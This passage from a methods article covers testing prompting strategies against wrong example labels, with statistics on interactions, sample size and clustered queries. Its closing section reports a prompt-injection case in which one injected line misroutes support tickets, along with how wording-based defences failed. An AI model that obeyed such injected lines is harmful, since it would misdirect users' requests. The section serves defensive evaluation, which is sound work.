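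Copying can't explain this, because copying the examples' label would have given the right answer. Bodner describes the model as steering away from whichever option the examples support, but doesn't identify the cause. Bodner wrote the examples into the descriptions of the matching options, so the model may be avoiding options with long descriptions. Wrong labels would then move the long text to wrong options and leave the right option's description short. This is a guess, but giving every option an equally long description would be an easy way to test it.

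Liquid's d1-ultra failed differently on support tickets for an invented X-ray laboratory. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without examples to 53.2% with the most similar ones. It sent 490 of 1,200 requests to a team called "Sample Environment", which was the right choice for only 94. Examples from the same pool raised the accuracy of Jev, Bodner's main model, by 4.7 points on these tickets. The drop in d1-ultra's accuracy is unexplained, as is its result on the contract clauses, where it scored 31% when two of three examples had wrong labels but 87% when all three did.

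## How should a strategy be tested before it is called robust?

Researchers should specify which label errors a strategy must withstand to be called robust, how its answers will be scored and how large a drop in score is acceptable. They should do this before seeing any results, because the same results can count as success or failure depending on these choices.

### Start with the aim and the scoring

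Answers should be scored against the true labels if the user's examples contain mistakes, and against the demonstrated labels if the user has redefined the task. It helps to try the chosen formula on an imaginary model that always gives the true answer, one that always follows the demonstrated rule, and one that guesses. Krishna Kumar's override rate is zero for all three, so this check would have shown before any experiment that the metric can't distinguish them.

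The scoring also needs a rule for answers that match none of the labels. Krishna Kumar left them out of the accuracy figures. Without examples, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave such answers to 12.2% of IMDB reviews. It labelled 92.4% of the other reviews correctly, or 81.1% of all reviews. Eight correctly labelled examples raised the published accuracy by only 1.3 points, to 93.7%. If they also made every answer match a label, the gain in accuracy across all reviews would be 12.6 points.

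Wrong labels on the queries also distort the results. In a two-class task, if a share e of these labels is wrong and the errors are unrelated to the prompt, every measured gain shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size. With 5% wrong labels, a gain of 8 points would appear as 7.2. Systematic errors can be more misleading. If the same annotators confused the same two classes in both the pool and the queries, a model that copies a wrong label from a similar example is scored as correct. The queries therefore need the most carefully checked labels in the experiment.

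### Cross the strategy with the label conditions

The full test runs the strategy and its baselines under ten label conditions:

| Label condition | What it tests | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The usual gain | True label |
| 10, 30 and 50% wrong, uniform | Scattered mistakes | True label |
| 10, 30 and 50% wrong, confusable | Mistakes that favour a plausible rival | True label |
| Random | What remains when labels carry no information | True label |
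| Flipped | Whether the strategy strengthens the prior or the labels | Both |
| Unrelated | Learning from the pairing, without help from the label names | Demonstrated label |

A noise rate of 10% is realistic, since Nahum and colleagues found 6% to 21% wrong labels in four datasets. The 30% condition is a stress test, and the 50% condition helps locate the point where the strategy stops working. With two classes, uniform and confusable noise are the same, and 50% noise amounts to random labels, so only six conditions remain.

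Bodner picked the similar classes for confusable noise by comparing the average embedding of each class's texts. Bodner did not use any model's answers to pick them, so the noise was not tailored to the weaknesses of any model under test.

Everything except the labels should stay the same across conditions. Qiu and colleagues, who changed the examples' texts rather than their labels, kept the instruction, label names, example order and queries fixed. Labels that are wrong at 10% noise should also stay wrong at 30%, so that the difference between the two levels doesn't come from a new random choice of which labels to corrupt.

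Some retrieval methods use labels to choose examples, for instance by taking one from each class, so wrong labels change which texts appear in the prompt. A researcher can let the texts change, as they would for a user with a mislabelled pool, or keep the texts fixed and change only their labels, which isolates the labels' effect. Researchers should state which version they used.

Tests with artificial labelling mistakes may also be a poor guide to how a strategy handles real ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions. Some conditions used images altered artificially, for example with blur or simulated snow, and others used unaltered photographs from a new source. Robustness to the artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to the natural ones. Wrong labels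 are a different problem, but this result is a good reason to add a condition with natural mistakes. If someone has rechecked the labels in a pool of examples, as Nahum and colleagues did with samples from theirs, a researcher can run the strategy once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones.

### Add comparisons that should show nothing, and some that should show harm

The strategy needs to be compared with three other prompts: one with no demonstrations, one with ordinary demonstrations, and one with added text that is as long as the strategy's but has no useful content. The third is needed because almost any change to a prompt shifts a model's answers a little.

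Bodner measured how often such shifts look like real improvements, using a loose screen that compared the right answer's log-probability with and without each edit. An edit passed if the 90% interval for the change excluded zero, the change went in the same direction under two wordings of the instruction, and the edit changed more answers than sending the same request twice did. Of 53 edits with no relevant content, 12 passed as helpful or harmful.

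These effects were probably real but negligible, and a significance test can detect even tiny effects with enough data. Bodner therefore also required a change of at least 0.04, which means the probability of the right answer rises or falls by about 4%. None of the 53 edits met this requirement. This result is partly built in, because 0.04 is just above the largest effects of the content-free edits. A team that sets its own minimum should check it on edits that weren't used to choose it.

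A test can also be too insensitive to detect harm. Bodner planted wrong labels among 60 fixed examples and ran two trials at each noise rate. The screen detected no harm at 2% or 5%, but detected it in one trial at 10% and in both at 20%. With such a screen, finding no harm at 5% would be weak evidence that this many wrong labels are harmless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that includes both kinds of check, one using two samples from the same model, which have no true difference, and the other using cases with a known effect.

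### Vary the prompt and the model, and record probabilities

A test should vary the number and position of the examples. A result with four examples may not hold with 64, and an average across positions can hide one where a single mistake does great damage. Jiao and colleagues avoided this second problem by corrupting each position in turn and reporting the loss for each.

A strategy should be tested again on each new model version. Bodner compared versions 1.13 and 1.14 of Jev, which gave the same answer to 94% to 97% of queries when the prompt had no examples. But on the items that both versions answered, the newer one lost 3.7 points more than the older one when the labels were wrong.

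Accuracy alone can miss a loss of confidence, as Kossen and colleagues found with random labels. Recording the probability of the right answer also makes a test more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of a model's answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of a single question's score is then:

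- 1/4 with one sampled answer, of which 1/12 is data noise and 1/6 prediction noise
- 1/8 with the average of four sampled answers
- 1/12 with the probability itself, which removes the prediction noise

The last option works only if the model answers directly. If it reasons first, the researcher has to sample several answers. Setting the temperature to zero makes answers less random, but Miller advises against it as a way to reduce noise. In a true-or-false version of the same example, a model at temperature zero would answer each question either always correctly or always wrongly. The variance would stay at 1/4, but all of it would be data noise, which repeated sampling cannot reduce.

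### Three claims that "robust" can mean

Write I(c) for the interaction, G(c) − G(correct), and m for a margin, the largest change that the user would consider unimportant. "Robust" can then refer to any of these claims:

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| The gain persists | G(c) > 0 |
| The strategy does no material harm | G(c) > −m |
| The gain is unchanged | I(c) lies between −m and m |

A gain that falls from 20 points to 6 persists but has changed a great deal. If the margin is 2 points, a gain that falls from 1 point to −0.5 no longer persists, but the strategy does no material harm and the gain has changed by less than the margin. The researcher has to fix the margin in advance, since they might otherwise choose one to suit the results. Bodner mostly used 2 points, as the smallest change a team would act on.

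A result supports a claim only if the whole confidence interval meets the claim's condition. For example, Jev's gain from retrieved examples with 30% confusable noise had a 90% interval from −1.5 to +2.9 points. This doesn't show that the gain persists, but it does rule out a loss of more than 2 points, although Bodner did not plan that test. The gain also clearly shrank, because the 90% interval for its drop ran from 6.0 to 8.2 points. Someone could therefore describe the strategy as either robust or fragile from the same experiment.

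### A worked example

Suppose a strategy gains 8 points with correct labels and loses 3 with noisy ones, and the standard errors of these estimates are 2 and 2.5 points. A standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2² + 2.5²), or about 3.2 points.

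| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with correct labels | +8 | 2.0 | +4.1 to +11.9 |
| Gain with noisy labels | −3 | 2.5 | −7.9 to +1.9 |
| Interaction | −11 | 3.2 | −17.3 to −4.7 |

The interaction's interval excludes zero, so the noise clearly reduced the gain. With noisy labels, the data are consistent with anything from a small gain to a loss of almost 8 points, so they don't show whether the strategy is harmful or harmless.

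One significant result and one non-significant result do not establish an interaction. Suppose the gain with noisy labels were +5, with a standard error of 3. Only the gain with correct labels would then be significant, but the interaction would be −3 with a standard error of 3.6, which is compatible with no change in the gain. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns of the same mistake in cancer research, where a treatment effect that is significant in only one group of patients need not differ between groups.

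In practice, both conditions should use the same queries, and the two gains are then correlated. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which works for two gains as well. With a correlation r, the standard error of the interaction is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 · r · SE₁ · SE₂).

If the correlation r is 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 3.2 to 2.3, and the interval narrows to between −15.5 and −6.5. A negative correlation would widen it. The correlation doesn't affect the interval for the noisy gain, so sharing queries makes it easier to show that the gain changed but not that the strategy hurts. The easiest way to get the right standard error is to calculate the interaction for each query and then analyse those differences.

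With a zero-shot baseline and true-label scoring, the baseline is the same in both conditions and cancels, so the interaction is accuracy with noisy examples minus accuracy with correct ones. Suppose that, out of 1,000 queries, the model answers 130 correctly only with the correct examples and 20 correctly only with the noisy ones. The interaction is then −11 points, with a paired standard error of 1.2 points. If accuracy were 88% with correct examples and 77% with noisy ones, treating the two conditions as independent would give a standard error of 1.7 points.

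The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* notes that having several possible measures of effect complicates interactions when outcomes are yes or no. Suppose a strategy raises accuracy from 90% to 95% with correct labels and from 60% to 68% with noisy ones. The gain grows from 5 to 8 in percentage points but shrinks from 0.75 to 0.35 in log-odds. The sign of a gain is the same on both scales, so a change of sign is easier to interpret than a change of size.

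### Interactions need more queries

An experiment large enough to measure a gain is often too small to show that the gain has changed. If both gains have the same standard error and are independent, the interaction's standard error is √2 times as large. Suppose noise removes a share x of the gain. Detecting the loss as reliably as the gain itself takes 2/x² times as many queries per condition:

| Share of the gain lost | Queries needed per condition |
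|---|---|
| 100% | 2 times as many |
| 70% | 4 times |
| 50% | 8 times |

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives the same factor of four for a 70% loss. It also calculates that if a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a follow-up with groups of the same size as the original's has only a 51% chance of detecting that a second condition removes the effect completely.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives a higher figure because it compares the interaction with the average effect over both conditions. The interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large, detecting it takes 4² = 16 times the sample. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would then have a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and statistically significant estimates of the interaction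 would on average be more than three times too large.

Detecting the interaction takes 4 times the sample size needed for the average effect if the two are equally large, and the same sample size if the interaction is twice as large. In the worked example, the average gain is 2.5 points and the interaction is 11, so the interaction is easier to detect. A modest experiment can therefore detect a sharp reversal but may miss a gain that only weakens. Using the same queries in both conditions reduces the sample size needed if the gains in the two conditions are positively correlated.

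### Testing for a change of sign

A significant interaction can mean that a gain shrank or that it turned into a loss. *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for SAS statistical software, describes the Gail–Simon test, which tests whether the sign changes. The test divides each condition's gain by its standard error, squares the result, and sums the squares separately for positive and negative gains. The smaller sum, Q, is the test statistic.

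In the worked example, the totals are (8/2)² = 16 and (−3/2.5)² = 1.44, so Q, the smaller of the two, is 1.44. With two independent conditions, the p-value is half the chance that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds Q, which is about 0.12. The test doesn't establish a change of sign, despite the clear interaction, because strong evidence of the gain can't make up for weak evidence of the loss. With a standard error of 2.5, the loss would have to exceed about 4.1 points to reach the 5% level.

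A non-significant result does not prove that the effect keeps the same sign. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes likelihood ratio tests, which include the Gail–Simon test, as biased and not very powerful for this purpose.

### Count independent evidence

A thousand answers can provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones, because results for queries of the same class tend to be correlated. For instance, retrieved examples may help with one kind of customer request and hurt with another. If the test has only 20 classes, adding more queries from each provides little evidence about how the strategy would do on other classes.

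Bodner measured how often different methods of calculating intervals find a false effect by taking real differences between prompts and reversing their sign for randomly chosen classes. This made the average effect zero, although the classes still differed. Intervals that treated each query as independent found a false effect 38% to 46% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. Resampling whole classes lowered the rate to between 8.5% and 8.8% with 8 to 25 classes, and a further correction for small numbers of classes lowered it to about 5%. When Bodner rechecked 25 positive results from the first four runs in this way, only 15 still counted as confirmed.

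Other test sets have natural groups too. Miller measured how much the standard error grows when several questions concern the same passage or are the same question in different languages. It grew by a factor of 3.05 on one reading test, 1.10 on another, and 1.88 on a set of translated maths problems.

Answers produced with the same demonstrations also form a group. If every query comes with the same 16 demonstrations, all the answers depend on one draw of demonstrations and, when some labels are wrong, on one draw of label errors. A researcher should repeat the test with many draws, as Qiu and colleagues did with 100. But if every draw is tested on the same 110 sentences, the 11,000 answers still cover only 110 sentences.

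Prompt wording is another source of error that more queries cannot remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines systems in which a language model rates texts or answers. Ordinary standard errors, which ignored the choice of wording and rating model, were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A supposed 95% confidence interval based on them would contain the true value only about 44% to 64% of the time.

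A large grid also produces false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%. The researcher can name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the others as exploratory, or use Holm's correction, as Bodner did. Holm's correction compares the smallest of n p-values with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

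### Robust for its level of accuracy

A strategy that raises accuracy with correct labels may also raise it with wrong labels, without making the model any better at coping with mistakes. Taori and colleagues separate these two effects with a pair of measures. In terms of prompts:

- Relative robustness is accuracy with the strategy minus accuracy without it, both with noisy labels. This is G(noisy).
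- Effective robustness is accuracy with noisy labels minus the accuracy that one would expect from the prompt's score with correct labels.

The expected value comes from a line fitted to many ordinary systems. For prompts, a researcher could fit the line to ordinary prompts that differ in wording and choice of examples. Suppose prompts that score 80% with clean labels usually score 70% with noisy ones, and prompts that score 88% usually score 76%. A strategy that raises the clean score from 80% to 88% and the noisy score from 70% to 75% has a relative robustness of +5 points and an effective robustness of −1. The strategy is worth using, but it offers no special protection against wrong labels.

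A method can also show effective robustness while lowering accuracy on the altered data. Taori and colleagues took classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to images and tested them on similar frames from the same video. These classifiers did 6.7 points better on average than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on the video frames by 8.5 points on average. A prompting strategy could likewise reduce the drop in accuracy from wrong labels simply by making the model less accurate throughout. Relative robustness matters more to a user choosing between two prompts, while effective robustness helps a researcher who wants to know whether a method deals with the mistakes themselves.

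### A fair test of conflicting examples

Some experiments aim to explain how a model handles conflicting examples, and these need stricter conditions. Jiao and colleagues propose three:

- Without examples, the model should do no better than chance, so that its prior can't settle the conflict.
- Correct examples should clearly outnumber corrupted ones, so that there is a right answer to infer from the prompt.
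- Each example should be independent of the others and give equally strong evidence for the rule.

Classifying film reviews fails the first condition, because a model can recognise praise without examples. Retrieved examples usually fail the third, because some resemble the query more than others. An arithmetic task with a hidden operator can meet all three. If one wrong example changes the answer in such a task, neither the model's prior nor the strength of that example's evidence explains the change.

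A test that meets these conditions is good for finding out why a model fails, but less useful for deciding whether to deploy a strategy, because in most real tasks the model has a useful prior that can protect it from wrong labels.

### From test results to a decision

Suppose a user thinks there is a probability q that the pool in use has the kind of noise that the researcher tested. Otherwise, its labels are correct. The strategy's expected gain is

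(1 − q) · G(correct) + q · G(noisy).

The probability q is the chance that the pool has a given noise rate, not the noise rate itself. If a user thinks there is a 20% chance that 30% of the pool's labels are wrong, q is 0.2. In the worked example, the expected gain is then 0.8 · 8 − 0.2 · 3, or 5.8 points. The expected gain falls to zero when q is 8/11, or about 73%.

This limit depends heavily on the estimate of −3, which is uncertain. If the true loss were 7.9 points, the edge of the interval, the expected gain would reach zero at about 50%. A user who can tolerate some risk could still adopt the strategy if q is 0.2, but at 0.6 the decision depends on a loss that the experiment measured poorly.

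In Bodner's results, retrieval gained Kev-4B 5.6 points with a clean pool but lost it 14.5 points when the pool had 30% confusable noise. Under the rule, the expected gain for Kev-4B is therefore negative once q exceeds about 28%. OpenAI Decisions still gained 0.2 points with the noisy pool, so on these estimates retrieval would be worth using for it at any q.

An average may be the wrong measure if a wrong decision does more harm than a right one does good, as may happen with benefit claims. The user should then count losses more heavily than gains. With more than two label conditions, the user weights the gain in each condition by that condition's probability, and the probabilities add up to one.

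### What a cheaper test can do

The obvious objection to such a protocol is the number of requests it requires. Ten label conditions, three example counts, two positions, three models and three prompts make 540 combinations, or 108,000 requests at 200 queries each.

This kind of testing is affordable for short classification tasks. The largest of Bodner's runs on public data collected 354,806 responses from eight models for under $18. Responses that need long reasoning or human grading can cost far more each. With an open model, Kossen and colleagues' method tests every number of examples in a single pass. Messing recommends a small pilot to estimate which design change would add the most precision.

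A minimum version needs only six combinations for one model:

1. A zero-shot prompt.
2. Ordinary demonstrations with correct labels.
3. Ordinary demonstrations with 30% confusable noise.
4. The strategy with correct labels.
5. The strategy with the same noise.
6. A content-free addition of the same length, with correct labels.

If the user has redefined the task, the test should use flipped labels or the user's own new labels instead of noisy ones, and score answers against the labels shown in the examples. Running 200 queries through each of the six combinations takes 1,200 requests, and a team can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

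A test of 100 to 200 queries can detect only large effects. Bodner found that tests of this size identified the better of two designs 79% to 97% of the time when the gain was large, but only 56% to 64% when the designs were about 0.8 points apart. If the strategy changes whether the answer is right for 15% of queries, the standard error of the gain with 200 queries is about 2.7 points. A test of that size can detect a loss of 10 points but can't rule out a loss of 2. Ruling out a 2-point loss with 80% power when the true gain is zero would take about 2,300 queries, or more if the queries come in groups.

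### Attackers who adapt

Even the full grid tests only mistakes the researcher chose in advance. If a strategy fails on none of 100 randomly corrupted prompts, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3% of prompts corrupted in the same way. The test doesn't measure how the strategy performs on the worst prompt an attacker could find, because an attacker doesn't choose at random and can keep trying until something works.

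Tests of Jev illustrate the difference. Bodner cites a study in which common injected instructions, of the kind an attacker might hide in a message, changed none of the model's correct answers. But when Bodner added one line naming a wrong team as the right one for a support ticket, accuracy fell from 87% to 33%. The first test alone could have made the model look safe. Three defences based on wording also failed against a search through 100 versions of the attack, even though the search had no access to the model's scores. Adding a warning sentence failed in at least 38% of cases, marking the message as untrusted data in 15%, and putting the claim in a separate field in 55%.

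Testing can find attacks that work, but only a proof can rule them out, and only for attackers with stated limits. For example, a system could divide the demonstrations into fixed, separate groups, get one answer from each group and take a majority vote. An attacker who alters up to m demonstrations can change at most m votes, so the winning answer is safe if it leads the second-place answer by more than 2m votes. If nine groups vote eight to one, altering any three demonstrations cannot change the result. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can alter a fourth demonstration, influence how the system forms the groups, or change the query itself.
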